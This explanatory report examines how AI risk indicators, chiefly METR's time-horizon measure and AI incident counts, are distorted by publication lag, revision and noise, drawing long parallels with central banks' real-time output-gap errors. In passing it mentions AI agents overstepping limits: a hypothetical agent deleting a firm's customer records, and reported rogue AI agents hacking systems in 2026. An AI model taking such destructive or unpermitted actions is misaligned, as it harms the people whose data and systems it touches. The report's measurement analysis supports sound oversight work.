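# Designing AI risk indicators that remain usable when they are lagged, revised and noisy

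## What are AI risk indicators, and how do lag, revision and noise affect them?

An AI risk indicator is a number that people track over time to judge how dangerous AI has become, or how much harm it already does. A capability indicator summarises what AI systems can do, and the most common kind is a score on a set of test problems. An incident indicator is a count or rate of events in which AI systems caused harm, nearly did, or acted outside their permitted limits. Governments and AI developers want these numbers for much the same reason that a central bank wants an inflation rate. They have to make decisions about something that is spread across thousands of firms and machines and that no one can see directly. Without numbers, problems can go unnoticed for longer. In a paper on revisions policy, the IMF names a lack of relevant data as a prominent cause of the late diagnosis of the financial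 crises of the 1990s.

A number can also mislead if it is published months after the events it describes, if its publisher later revises it, or if it contains errors that no revision corrects.

This section uses one capability indicator and one incident indicator as examples. The capability indicator is the time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, at which a fitted curve predicts that an AI model will succeed half the time. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, gives each model a set of mostly software tasks, records its successes and failures, and fits the curve to them. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon describes how hard a task the model can manage, not how long it works alone, and that the model usually finishes much faster than a person would. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025),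 which introduced the measure, estimated the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes and found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Planners need this doubling time to guess how long a safeguard will remain adequate.

The incident indicator is the number of reported incidents per quarter. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near harms from AI systems, comes close to providing this number. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) counted 148 new entries for May to July 2026, up from 109 in the previous three months and 108 in the three months before that. Atherton warns against reading this rise of more than a third as a sudden jump in incidents. Many of the 148 entries came from working through older reporting. An election story in Kosovo prompted a deliberate search of past local press coverage, which produced a cluster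 of entries, and another entry concerns a wrongful arrest in Maryland in June 2021. The figure therefore measures how many incidents the editors processed in those months rather than how many occurred.

### Why governments want these numbers

By 2021 several institutions, including Stanford University and the OECD, were compiling figures that compared countries' strength in AI. Whittlestone and Clark (2021), in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, argued that governments should build their own capacity to measure AI, because convening experts whenever a question came up was too slow. They distinguish measurement (gathering information that reduces uncertainty) from monitoring (repeating the measurement to detect change). One of their models is inflation, which governments measure to help manage the economy, but they thought governments did not yet use numbers to govern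 AI in any systematic way.

Whittlestone and Clark wanted data series that include scores on research benchmarks, the computing power developers use, the spread of AI across industries and a national record of concrete harms. The uses include early warning, checking whether products comply with regulation and deciding which research to fund. They wanted the state to own the core of the system, since companies would otherwise come to "mark their own work". They predicted that if governments did nothing, new deployments would catch governments by surprise and hurried, ill-informed laws would follow.

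Whittlestone and Clark's proposal does not settle how good a number has to be before anyone acts on it. They also expressly declined to ask for privileged access to companies, and expected governments to test what any customer could buy. This limit is a problem now because some decisions that depend on capability indicators concern unreleased models.

The clearest of these decisions is whether to release a model. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) treats a model's level of capability as the most important risk indicator a developer has, and recommends capability thresholds that trigger safeguards. A developer following it tests a model and, if the result reaches the threshold, adds protections or holds the model back. In practice, developers often don't set a numerical threshold. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer's framework 10%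 for quantitative thresholds because it listed categories of benchmark without saying which benchmarks or what scores would count as high risk.

Incidents prompt a second group of decisions. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws that cover incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), so whether a company has a legal duty now depends on whether an event meets a definition. Incidents also prompt governments to take unscheduled action. In September 2026, amid alarm over AI systems that had gone rogue, California's governor ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The order revived parts of a bill he had vetoed two years earlier.

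### One reading, from the event to its third published value

Suppose that a national registry counts AI incidents each quarter and publishes each count three times, at one, three and six months after the quarter ends. The registry and its numbers are invented, but the timetable resembles the example GDP schedule in the IMF's *Quarterly National Accounts Manual* (2017). In this example, an AI agent deletes a firm's customer records on 12 February.

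| Date | What happens | Published count for January–March |
|---|---|---|
| 12 February | The agent deletes the records | none yet |
| 3 April | The firm discovers the loss | none yet |
| 30 April | The registry publishes its first value | 40 |
| 9 May | The firm files its report | 40 |
| 30 June | The registry adds 12 late reports, this one among them | 52 |
| 30 September | The registry removes 5 duplicates | 47 |

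The reference date of this reading is the period it describes, January to March, regardless of when it is published. The publication lag is the time from the reference date to the first published value, here 30 days from the end of the quarter. The deleted records don't enter the count until 30 June, 138 days after the event.

A vintage is the version of a series that was available on a given date. The first-quarter value is 40 in the April vintage, 52 in the June vintage and 47 by October. A revision is the difference between a later and an earlier value for the same reference date, so this value was revised by plus 12 and then by minus 5. An official making a decision on 15 May had only the 40. Economists call the data available at the time real-time data, and they keep old vintages so that they can reconstruct it. Anyone who judges the May decision by the October value may blame the official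 for ignoring a figure that did not yet exist.

If the government has promised an inquiry whenever the count reaches 50, the April value is too low to trigger one, the June value is high enough, and by the end of September the count is below 50 again. Revisions can also distort trends. If the count for the previous quarter stood at 44 in April, with most of its late reports already in, a first value of 40 for the latest quarter looks like a decline. A fair comparison uses values of the same age, because older values include more of the late reports.

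Measurement noise is error that makes a reading differ from the true quantity, and revisions may not remove it. If 60 incidents took place but 13 victims never told anyone, the count will stay 13 short however often it is revised. In capability indicators, noise comes largely from the choice of test tasks. METR (2026) estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 320 minutes, with an uncertainty range of 170 to 729 minutes.

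### Why published values change

Statistical offices sort revisions by cause because different causes need different remedies. *Topic 4 Revisions Analysis* reproduces a 2014 classification from Eurostat, the EU's statistical office: additional data, routine adjustments such as seasonal ones, new methods and concepts, and the correction of errors. AI indicators involve little seasonal adjustment, but their definitions change a lot, so a slightly different set of categories suits them better: late-arriving data, corrected errors, changed methods and changed definitions.

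Data usually arrive late. According to the IMF manual, the first estimate of a quarter's GDP may use only two months of figures for some industries, with statisticians extrapolating the third. Incident counts are also incomplete for the most recent period. Weill Cornell Medicine, a medical school in New York, learned on 6 September 2026 that researchers had used patient data in AI tools without authorisation, and the AI Incident Database dates its report of the case 14 November, ten weeks later. Late reports can only raise a plain count of events. If they raise it by a similar proportion every quarter, an analyst can learn the pattern and allow for it in advance.

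Mistakes follow no such pattern. In March 2026 METR fixed an error in its curve-fitting procedure that had made every curve slightly too shallow, which tended to lower the time horizons of weak models and raise those of strong ones. METR (2026) reported that the correction cut the figures for recent models by up to 20%. When old models score too low and new ones too high, progress between them looks faster than it was.

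A change of method alters how an indicator measures something, but not what it is meant to measure. In January 2026 METR enlarged its collection of tasks from 170 to 228 and moved its tests to different software. It re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models in the old series, so the other 19 have no estimate under the new method. Methods for classifying incidents change too. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes using a language model to sort incidents into categories. After the researchers revised its instructions, the model matched or exceeded the level of agreement among human coders on all five classification schemes in a pilot sample. This improvement also means that the same incidents could fall into different categories before and after the revision.

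Changes in definition are more likely to mislead, because an indicator can keep its name while what it measures changes. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* states that the monitor was previously called the AI Incidents Monitor; the name now includes "hazards", which are events that could have led to harm. Legal definitions can exclude events that alarm people. California's first AI safety law did not cover a 2026 hack by OpenAI's AI agents, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. A count of incidents covered by that law would have omitted the hack, and a broader law would raise the count even if AI systems behaved no differently.

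A change in an indicator's method can also change its definition. METR thinks its new tasks probably differ somewhat in difficulty from the old ones, and accepts a slight change in the quantity being estimated in exchange for a better collection of tasks. Official statisticians make the same trade-off less often. Eurostat schedules major overhauls about every five years, whereas METR's first set of tasks lasted ten months.

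### When no value is final

The registry's third value could in principle be final. Once all reports have arrived and duplicates have been removed, the number of reported incidents stops changing, and an analyst can compare it with the first value to see how far off the early figures tend to be.

A model's time horizon never settles in that way, because it exists only as a point on a fitted curve, and a different set of tasks would give a different curve. Later vintages may use better tasks and sounder statistics, but each is still an estimate. Any figure for the true number of incidents, as opposed to the number reported, also remains an estimate.

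Small revisions are therefore weak evidence of accuracy. METR's fitting error affected successive vintages until March 2026, and comparing them with each other would not have exposed it. The size of past revisions is a fair guide to the total error only when the series ends in an observed value.

### The central bank's version of the problem

Central banks have worked with an unobservable quantity of this kind for decades. Congress has instructed the US central bank, the Federal Reserve, to keep prices stable and employment as high as is sustainable. The Fed's main tool is a short-term interest rate. When it raises the rate, borrowing costs more, households and firms spend less, and firms raise their prices more slowly. Cutting the rate has the opposite effect.

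To set interest rates well, a central bank relies on the output gap, the difference between what the economy produces and what it could produce without raising inflation. Statisticians can measure actual output, with some revision, but they can only infer potential output. *Discretion versus policy rules in practice* (Taylor, 1993) observed that judging potential output involves predicting productivity, how many people will want to work, and the level of unemployment that the economy tends towards.

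The same paper contains the best-known formula for setting the rate, now called the Taylor rule:

r = p + 0.5y + 0.5(p − 2) + 2

Here r is the interest rate in percent, p is inflation over the previous four quarters, and y is the output gap in percent. Taylor measured y against a steady trend in output; later versions use an estimate of potential output. The first p and the final 2 together set the rate two points above inflation, which Taylor took to be the level that neither stimulates the economy nor slows it. The term 0.5(p − 2) adds half a point for every point by which inflation exceeds a target of 2 percent. Since p appears twice, one extra point of inflation raises the rate by one and a half points. The Federal Reserve's *Principles for the Conduct of Monetary Policy* treats this more-than-one-for-one response as a principle in its own right, because a rise of less than one point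 would make borrowing cheaper after adjusting for inflation. The term 0.5y adds half a point for every percent by which output exceeds its potential. With inflation at 2 percent and no output gap, the formula gives a rate of 4 percent.

An error in y makes the rule give the wrong interest rate. If inflation is 3 percent and the bank's staff estimate that output is 2 percent below potential, the rule gives 3 − 1 + 0.5 + 2, or 4.5 percent. Suppose economists conclude years later that output was actually 1 percent above potential. The rule would then have given 6 percent, so the bank set the rate 1.5 points too low even though it applied the formula correctly.

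Taylor did not want anyone to follow the formula mechanically, and the Federal Reserve's *Policy Rules and How Policymakers Use Them* describes officials consulting several such rules without being bound by any of them. Judgement helps with events that a formula leaves out, such as a stock-market crash, but it helps less when the estimate of the output gap is bad, because policymakers are often looking at the same estimate.

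The comparison with AI is an inference from this literature, not a finding in it, and errors affect decisions differently in the two cases. Under the Taylor rule, half of any error in the output gap carries over into the interest rate, whatever the size of the gap. With a capability threshold, an error has no effect when the reading is far from the threshold, but even a small error near it can determine whether a developer releases a model.

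## What happened when central banks acted on data that were later revised?

Taylor's rule became famous partly because it closely tracked the Federal Reserve's interest rate from 1987 to 1992. But Taylor computed the rule from the output and inflation figures available in early 1993, which the officials who set the rate in 1988 did not have. Orphanides (1997), in *Monetary Policy Rules Based on Real-Time Data*, calculated the rate the rule would have given using the data available at the time.

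### The rule with the data of the day

Orphanides, an economist at the Fed, took his numbers from the Greenbook, a forecast that the Fed's staff prepared before each meeting of its rate-setting committee and released to the public five years later. He used one Greenbook from around the middle of each quarter. By then statisticians had published a first estimate of the previous quarter's output, and the staff had forecast the current quarter's. For potential output, he used a series that Fed staff calculated at the time. He then reran the same rule on the data as they stood in November 1994.

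The differences between the two sets of interest rates had a standard deviation of 0.58 percentage points and reached almost 2 points. Quarterly changes in the Fed's actual rate had a standard deviation of 0.54 points, so the error from the data was about as large as a typical policy change. A forecaster who assumed every quarter that the Fed would leave its rate unchanged would have been more accurate than one who applied the rule to real-time data.

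Most of the difference in the average level came from the output gap. In real time, the economy seemed to be running 1.25 percent below potential on average, compared with 0.23 percent in the 1994 data. For this reason alone, a bank that followed the rule would have set its rate about half a point too low.

Waiting a little longer for better data would not have solved the problem. Orphanides also tracked how the recommended rate for each quarter changed over the following year as the data were revised. After four quarters, the changes had a standard deviation of 0.67 percentage points, and one was 1.7 points. Estimates of the output gap were still changing by about half a point between the third and fourth quarters after the quarter they described. A rule that uses last quarter's published figures instead of a forecast for this quarter therefore has much the same problem.

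Revised data can also mislead people about why policymakers acted as they did. On revised data, the Fed seems to have held its rate below the one the rule prescribed in 1992, and some observers explained this as a sensible response to "financial headwinds", the difficult credit conditions of that year. On real-time data, the Fed's rate was above the rule's throughout 1992, so there was no unusual easing to explain. The recovery looked much weaker at the time than it did later. The committee that dates US recessions announced only in December 1992 that the last one had ended in March 1991.

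### Imaginary slack in the 1970s

The errors of the 1970s were several times larger than half a point, and they coincided with the worst US inflation since the Second World War. Taylor argued in 1999 that his rule would have called for much higher interest rates in that decade and so would have helped the Fed avoid the inflation, but he again used data published long afterwards. Orphanides (2000), in *Activist Stabilization Policy and Inflation*, recalculated the rule's recommended rate for every quarter from late 1968 to the end of 1979, using only figures that the government had published by that quarter. The resulting rates were close to those the Fed set, and not consistently higher. Like the Fed's rates, they fell in the recessions of 1970 and 1974.

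The reason is that official figures at the time showed substantial slack, meaning output below potential, that does not appear in later estimates. The real-time output gap was too low by about 2 percentage points in 1969 and by more than 10 points in 1975. Because the rule gives the gap a weight of one half, these errors lowered the recommended rate by about 1 point in 1969 and more than 5 points in 1975. Early data also understated inflation by over a point in the two years before it rose sharply in 1974, which lowered the recommended rate by another point and a half.

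Some of the error came from the output data, perhaps as much as 5 points in 1975. The rest came from estimates of potential output by the president's Council of Economic Advisers. The Council assumed that potential output grew by 4 percent a year until the end of 1969 and by 4.3 percent from 1970. This was reasonable, since the economy had grown by 4.2 percent a year from 1950 to 1969. But productivity growth had already begun to slow, and output grew by only 2.8 percent a year from 1970 to 1998. The Council's revisions lagged the slowdown throughout, with its figure cut to 4 percent in 1974, 3.75 in 1976, 3.5 in 1977 and 3 in 1979.

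The Council also took 4 percent as the natural rate of unemployment, the rate at which inflation neither rises nor falls. The Congressional Budget Office later put it at about 6 percent for the early 1970s. Economists of the time estimated that each point of excess unemployment meant about three points of lost output, so this assumption alone could overstate slack by about 6 points.

These estimates of the output gap influenced policy decisions. In August 1970 the Fed's policy committee was evenly divided over whether to ease further while inflation was above 4 percent. One governor argued for easing because the staff's projections implied that output would be 5.5 to 6 percent below potential by the following spring, which he thought unsatisfactory as a goal of policy. The committee eased. The output projections were accurate, but on later estimates of potential output the gap was nowhere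 near that large.

Orphanides gives a rule of thumb for the damage, which follows from the Taylor rule. Inflation p can stabilize only when the interest rate is at its neutral level, two percentage points above inflation. The rule gives that rate only if its other two terms, which depend on the output gap y and on inflation, cancel, so that 0.5y + 0.5(p − 2) = 0, or p = 2 − y. If the bank follows the rule perfectly but keeps believing that y is −6 when it is really zero, inflation settles at 8 percent instead of 2.

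### Bad data or a weak response?

Richard Clarida, Jordi Galí and Mark Gertler blamed the high inflation of the 1970s on the Fed's policy rather than its data. They estimated how the Fed set its interest rate in different periods and concluded that before 1979 it raised the rate by less than one point for each extra point of expected inflation. Real borrowing costs then fall as inflation rises, which pushes inflation up further. If they are right, a perfect estimate of the output gap would not have prevented the high inflation.

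Estimates of this kind are sensitive to the choice of data, and Clarida, Galí and Gertler used revised data. Orphanides estimated the Fed's response to inflation for 1987 to 1992 using several sets of data. The estimate was near 1.5 with revised data, as in the Taylor rule. It could be as low as zero with real-time figures for the current quarter, which would make the policy of a successful period look destabilising. It was close to 1.5 again with the staff's real-time forecasts for three or four quarters ahead. These estimates are imprecise because they are based on only 24 quarters. Still, researchers need to know which inflation figures officials were looking at before they can estimate how strongly officials responded.

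Taylor replied to the work on the 1970s that the official estimates of potential output were political numbers that serious analysts of the time did not rely on. If he is right, applying a policy rule to those estimates reveals little about what a competent central bank would have done.

The evidence is mixed on whether officials believed the published estimates of potential output. As evidence that they did, Orphanides's 2002 version of *Activist Stabilization Policy and Inflation* notes that several textbooks of the 1970s plotted and discussed the official series. It also cites Peter Clark, whose work led to the official overhaul of 1977, and who wrote that research from 1964 to 1974 had produced estimates similar to those of the Council of Economic Advisers or somewhat higher. By 1976, however, officials may well have stopped believing the published number. The Fed kept its rate that year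 about 2 points above the rate the policy rule prescribed, which is where the rule would have put it if the output gap had been 4 points smaller. In January 1977 the Council cut its estimate of potential output for 1976 by exactly that much.

Nikolsko-Rzhevskyy and Papell (2009), in *Taylor Rules and the Great Inflation*, addressed Taylor's objection by using research on the natural rate of unemployment published during the 1970s. They explain that the dispute still matters because a Taylor rule with a 2 percent inflation target is a poor guide to policy if it describes the Fed policy that produced the Great Inflation in the 1970s.

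The two explanations are compatible, because a bad estimate of the gap does more harm when policy responds weakly to inflation. In the Taylor rule, a lasting 6-point error in the gap leads to 8 percent inflation if the weight on the inflation term is 0.5, but 5 percent if the weight is 1. Orphanides shows that following the Taylor rule with the figures the government was publishing would probably not have prevented the inflation, which is a narrower claim than that bad data caused it. Some of those involved blamed the estimates. Herbert Stein, who chaired the Council under President Nixon, later called the belief in a 4 percent natural rate of unemployment its most serious error.

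### Telling trend from cycle at the end of a series

What happened in the 1970s could have been unusual, or the fault of one government office. In *The Unreliability of Output Gap Estimates in Real Time* (2001; journal version 2002), Orphanides and van Norden tested eight standard methods of estimating the output gap on US data from 1966 to 1997. Each method splits output into a trend, which represents potential output, and a cycle, which is the gap.

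They computed the gap three times. For the real-time estimate, they took the data vintage available in each quarter from an archive, applied the method to it, and kept only the latest point. For the second estimate, they used the corrected data published in early 2000 but cut the series off at the quarter in question. For the final estimate, they applied the method once to the whole 2000 series. The first two estimates differ only because the data were corrected. Any remaining difference between the real-time and final estimates comes from hindsight, since the final estimate also uses data from later quarters.

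| Method | Typical size of the final gap | Typical revision | Revision from corrected data alone | Quarters with the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 3.9 | 5.1 | 1.4 | 49% |
| Line with a bend in 1973 | 2.6 | 1.8 | 1.1 | 22% |
| Quadratic curve | 2.7 | 2.9 | 1.1 | 35% |
| Hodrick–Prescott filter (a smooth, flexible curve) | 1.7 | 1.8 | 0.7 | 41% |
| Watson model (steady average growth) | 2.4 | 2.8 | 1.2 | 42% |
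| Kuttner model (Watson plus inflation) | 3.6 | 4.0 | 1.1 | 49% |
| Harvey–Clark model (drifting growth) | 2.2 | 1.8 | 0.7 | 34% |
| Gerlach–Smets model (Harvey–Clark plus inflation) | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 41% |

The first three columns of numbers are in percent of output. The size of the gap is measured by its standard deviation, and the revisions are root mean squares, a kind of average that gives large revisions more weight. The parts of a revision can offset each other, so they do not add up to the total.

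For six of the eight methods of estimating the output gap, the typical revision was larger than the typical gap. With two methods, the real-time estimate was wrong almost half the time about whether the economy was above or below potential. The trend line with a bend did best, partly because Orphanides and van Norden assumed that an economist would have known about the 1973 slowdown from 1977 onwards.

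In nearly every row, corrections to the data account for the smaller part of the revision. (The exception is the Gerlach–Smets model, whose parameters were unusually unstable.) The larger part arises because the trend is hard to estimate at the end of the series. Suppose output has grown by 1 percent a quarter for years and then stands still for a year, which leaves it about 4 percent below its old path. The gap is −4 percent if this is a recession and output will catch up, but zero if potential output has also stopped growing. The data up to that point are identical in both cases, so only data from later quarters can distinguish them. In real time, the straight-line method showed an extreme recession at the trough of 1975, but in the final series the gap for the same quarters is roughly zero.

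Measuring output perfectly on the first day would remove only a modest part of the error in early estimates of the output gap. More elaborate models did not help much either. Inflation should carry information about the gap, but the models that used it had more parameters to estimate and were no more reliable than simpler ones.

The errors were also persistent. The correlation between one quarter's revision and the next ranged from 0.80 to 0.96, so a bank that was wrong in spring was usually wrong in the same direction in autumn, and averaging over a few quarters would not have helped. Estimates of how the gap had changed since the previous quarter were less affected by this error than estimates of its level. Around the peaks of the business cycle, when a bank most needs to know that the economy is overheating, all eight methods underestimated the gap on average, seven of them by more than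 1.5 points.

By analogy, trends in AI capability should have an end-of-series problem. A new model whose time horizon lies well above the trend line may be an outlier or the first sign of a shorter doubling time, and measuring that model more precisely would not be enough to determine which it is.

### The same errors in other countries

Grigoli, Herman and colleagues, in *Output gap uncertainty and real-time monetary policy*, looked for the same pattern in 176 countries, using successive vintages of the International Monetary Fund's database for 1990 to 2007. Few countries had official output gap estimates that went back far enough, so the researchers computed most of the gaps with a Hodrick–Prescott filter. They then compared the first estimate for each year with the estimate seven years later.

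The median first estimate put output 1 percent below potential, and the median final estimate put it only 0.2 percent below. About a third of the estimates changed sign. First estimates tended to overstate slack for two reasons. Statisticians tended to revise past output upwards, and later growth tended to fall short of the IMF's forecasts, which lowered the final estimate of potential output. The bias was much smaller with a more flexible trend. But estimates by the IMF's own country teams, which were available mainly for advanced economies, were at least as biased as the filter's.

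The estimates took years to settle. The typical country's gap estimate changed by 0.9 points in the year after it was first made, and two years later it was still changing by nearly half a point. After seven years, a quarter of countries still had revisions of half a point. Revisions were 30 to 50 percent larger in downturns than in normal times.

A predictable error does little harm because users can subtract it, but these revisions were hard to predict. Grigoli and colleagues tried to explain the size of the revisions using growth surprises, inflation, the quality of a country's statistics and other characteristics. Together, these factors explained 16 percent of the variation in the main regression, even though it included some information that nobody would have had in time. Subtracting the average bias does not help much either, because the median revision was 0.75 points and the standard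 deviation was 3.9.

In five Latin American countries whose central banks target inflation, the first estimates of the gap were almost no help in predicting later inflation, except in Colombia. The revisions explained 40 to 50 percent of later inflation on average. This link between revisions and inflation should not exist if the central banks had found the missing information elsewhere and acted on it.

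### Can anyone produce a stable estimate?

Adding unemployment to a model seems to make early estimates of the output gap more reliable, though adding inflation did not. *Which Output Gap Estimates Are Stable in Real Time and Why?* (Barbarino, Berge and colleagues, 2020), by four economists at the Federal Reserve, compares a wider set of models on data from 1965 to 2018. With a model that used output alone, the typical revision was as large as the typical gap, and the first estimate had the right sign 65 percent of the time. Adding the unemployment rate reduced the typical revision to 56 percent of the gap, and the first estimate then had the right sign 81 percent of the time.

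They traced most of the improvement to a smaller end-of-series problem. Unemployment rises in a recession, so it helps show whether a fall in output is cyclical. A belief about unemployment was one of the main errors of the 1970s, because the Council had fixed the natural rate at 4 percent and was slow to change it. These models instead let the trend in unemployment change as data arrive.

The Fed staff's estimates also improved. The typical revision was 1.85 times the size of the gap for 1975 to 1997 and about half the size of the gap for 1998 to 2013. A model that always put the gap at zero would never need revising, so Barbarino and colleagues also tested how well each estimate forecast inflation and how closely it matched the interest rates the Fed later set. No model did best on every test, and none forecast inflation significantly better than the staff's estimate.

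All of these studies measure error as the distance from a later estimate, which may also be wrong. Quast and Wolters (2023), in *The Federal Reserve's Output Gap*, a working paper from Frankfurt, show how much the measured error depends on which vintage a researcher treats as final. Edge and Rudd had earlier found that the Fed's estimates became far more reliable after the mid-1990s. They compared the estimates for 1994 to 2006 with the vintage of October 2008, and the typical revision was 53 percent of the gap. When Quast and Wolters used the vintage of December 2016 instead, the figure rose to 92 percent, and the improvement over the 1980s was no longer statistically significant.

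Most of the change came from a single revision in March 2012, when the Fed's staff rethought potential output after the financial crisis and raised their estimates of the output gap as far back as 2001. The bias towards slack that marked the 1980s did disappear in the later period, whichever vintage is used. But a series can look reliable because nobody has yet had a reason to re-examine it. This also weakens the favourable result for the staff's estimates up to 2013, since Barbarino and colleagues compared them with a vintage from the end of that year.

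The newest vintage isn't necessarily the best either. When staff change a trend to fit recent years, they can also revise figures from decades earlier for consistency, without new evidence about those decades. Quast and Wolters propose judging each estimate against the first vintage after the next recession that brings a substantial revision. This is sensible, but it is still a convention, because no later observation will reveal the true gap.

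Orphanides and van Norden had anticipated part of the objection. They argued that if revisions improve an estimate, their size gives a lower bound on the original error, because the final figure contains some error too. The assumption that revisions improve the estimate is easy to accept for the 1970s, since three more decades of slower growth confirmed that potential output had been overestimated. It is harder to accept for a half-point revision made two years after the event.

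### AI makes the gap harder to estimate

AI is now adding to the difficulty because it raises demand and supply at the same time, as Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI and the global economy*, a July bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks. US spending on data centres and their equipment has reached 0.8 percent of GDP, which raises demand now. AI may also raise potential output, but when and by how much is uncertain. Strong growth could therefore mean an overheating economy or a more productive one, and the natural rates of interest and unemployment may also be shifting. A central bank that overestimates the gain in supply will keep its interest rate too low.

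The median forecast in the bulletin is that AI will add about 0.5 percentage points a year to productivity growth. If a central bank builds this into its estimate of potential output and the gain does not arrive, after four years it will see 2 points of slack that do not exist, and the Taylor rule will give a rate 1 point too low. This would be a smaller version of the mistake made in the early 1970s. Aldasoro and colleagues suggest moving gradually as data come in. According to Axios' *Why AI makes central banking tougher*, the Fed has set up task forces on AI's effect on jobs and productivity, on measuring inflation and on collecting economic data, and they are due to report by the end of 2026.

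Unemployment may also become a less reliable cross-check. The bulletin reports that between 2023 and 2025 the unemployment rate rose by an average of 0.75 percentage points in the countries best prepared for AI and stayed flat in the others. If that rise is cyclical, it indicates slack, and a lower interest rate would help. If it occurred because AI left people with skills that employers no longer want, the natural rate of unemployment has risen, and treating the increase as slack would repeat the Council's error of 1970.

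## How much do measures of AI capability change after publication?

Economists can say how unreliable estimates of the output gap were because they kept the old figures. Capability indicators have a much shorter history, but METR's time horizon already has several vintages. METR has published estimates for the same models from two sets of tasks, publicly corrected a statistical mistake, and added much longer tasks in November 2026. There are too few estimates for firm statistics, but enough to see which errors occur and which matter.

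### From test results to a time horizon

The task set METR introduced in January 2026, Time Horizon 1.1 (TH1.1), has 228 tasks in 79 families of similar tasks. METR times skilled professionals on each task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. Where it has no usable times, it relies on an expert's estimate. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that 29% of tasks have estimated lengths, including 26 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more.

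The AI model then attempts each task several times, usually six or eight, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. METR fits this curve to the results:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here t is the time a task takes a human, and p is the model's predicted chance of success. Fitting picks the h and β that make the observed passes and failures most likely. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. It also gives the 80% time horizon, which is h × (1/4)^(1/β). If h is 120 minutes, the 80% horizon is 30 minutes when β is 1 but only 7.5 minutes when β is 0.5, so two models with the same 50% horizon can differ a lot in reliability.

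The uncertainty range comes from a bootstrap, which randomly resamples task families, then tasks within those families, then attempts at those tasks, and refits the curve. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the range. The range accounts for chance in which tasks METR included, but not for errors in the human completion times or in the assumed shape of the curve.

### The January 2026 revision

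When METR moved from its first set of tasks (TH1) to TH1.1, METR listed both values for seven models:

| Model | TH1, minutes | TH1.1, minutes | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 0314 | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 1106 | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

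Horizons range over orders of magnitude, so it is natural to average the changes in logarithms. The mean absolute revision is 0.33 in natural logarithms, a factor of 1.4, which is equivalent to about two months of progress at the pace METR estimated for recent years. The mean signed revision is −0.04, so a check for overall bias would have found almost none.

The revisions lowered the estimated horizons of both older models and raised those of all five newer ones. Opus 4.5's horizon was 54 times as long as the earlier GPT-4's in the first vintage and 91 times as long in the second. The estimated doubling time for models released since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, even though no AI model had changed.

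These revisions are small compared with those to the output gap, where the typical revision was often larger than the typical gap. For the seven time horizons, the typical revision is about a quarter of the typical variation among the models, calculated here in logarithms. This comparison makes the time horizon revisions look relatively smaller, because most of the variation among these models comes from the upward trend, which economists remove when they estimate an output gap.

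Comparisons between neighbouring models changed much more. Before the revision, the later GPT-4's measured horizon was 57% longer than the earlier one's; afterwards it was 3% longer. Opus 4.5's horizon went from more than twice GPT-5's to one and a half times as long. One of METR's researchers had warned against reading much into such differences. In a note on the measure's limitations, METR argues that it makes little sense to care whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

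METR points out that the new estimates generally lie within the old uncertainty ranges. Six of the seven do, but the new estimate for the later GPT-4 is 3.6 minutes, below the old range of 4.0 to 16.1 minutes. This is less reassuring than it seems because the ranges allow for an entirely new set of tasks, whereas METR kept 155 of its original 170 tasks and left 102 of them unchanged. With so much overlap, the estimates should have moved less than the ranges allow.

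The new testing software had a smaller effect. On the old tasks, switching software lowered GPT-4o's horizon by 35% and raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's by 34%, but these figures include random variation from rerunning the tasks. On the new tasks, the three models that METR ran with both programs had nearly the same horizons with each.

The estimated doubling time depends even more on the starting year than on the vintage. Under TH1.1, it is 131 days for models since 2023 but 89 days for models since 2024. For the whole period since 2019, it is 196 days in both vintages, partly because METR reused its old values for the three earliest models. A planner estimating how fast capability is growing now therefore faces a version of the end-of-series problem. A short window shows a real acceleration sooner but gives more weight to a few noisy recent models.

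Old values also remain in use after a revision. After its May 2026 update, METR still gave GPT-5 a horizon of around 2 hours and 17 minutes in its FAQ. That is the TH1 figure, and the TH1.1 figure is over three and a half hours.

### Mistakes and defensible choices

In March 2026, METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake, a penalty on steep slopes, that is still present in both columns of the January table. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that the correction lowered the value for Claude Opus 4.6, then the leading model, from the first published figure of about 14.5 hours to about 12.

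A mistake has a right answer. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from choices that a competent statistician could make either way, and METR tried out several of them:

| Source of uncertainty | Effect on the 50% horizon of recent models |
|---|---|
| Which tasks are in the set | Often a factor of 2 in either direction |
| Shape of the fitted curve | Reasonable alternatives lower it by up to 35% |
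| Leaving out publicly available tasks | Usually 5–10% either way, but −40% for Opus 4.6 |
| Errors in the human times | Correction might lower it by about 30%, with anything from 0 to 60% possible |

The published uncertainty ranges include only the first of these. The 40% drop for Opus 4.6 comes almost entirely from a handful of tasks on which the model did far better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on any of the public tasks, and METR suspects the result simply shows how much a few tasks can matter.

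A few careless failures on very short tasks can raise a model's measured time horizon. The formula predicts near-certain success on those tasks, so the failures make the whole curve shallower, and a shallower curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. When METR recalculated the curve as if Opus 4.6 had passed every task under 15 minutes, the model's horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. An indicator that can fall when performance improves is awkward for anyone who has tied a decision to it, but METR found a substantial effect of this kind only for Opus 4.6, the model closest to the limit of the task set.

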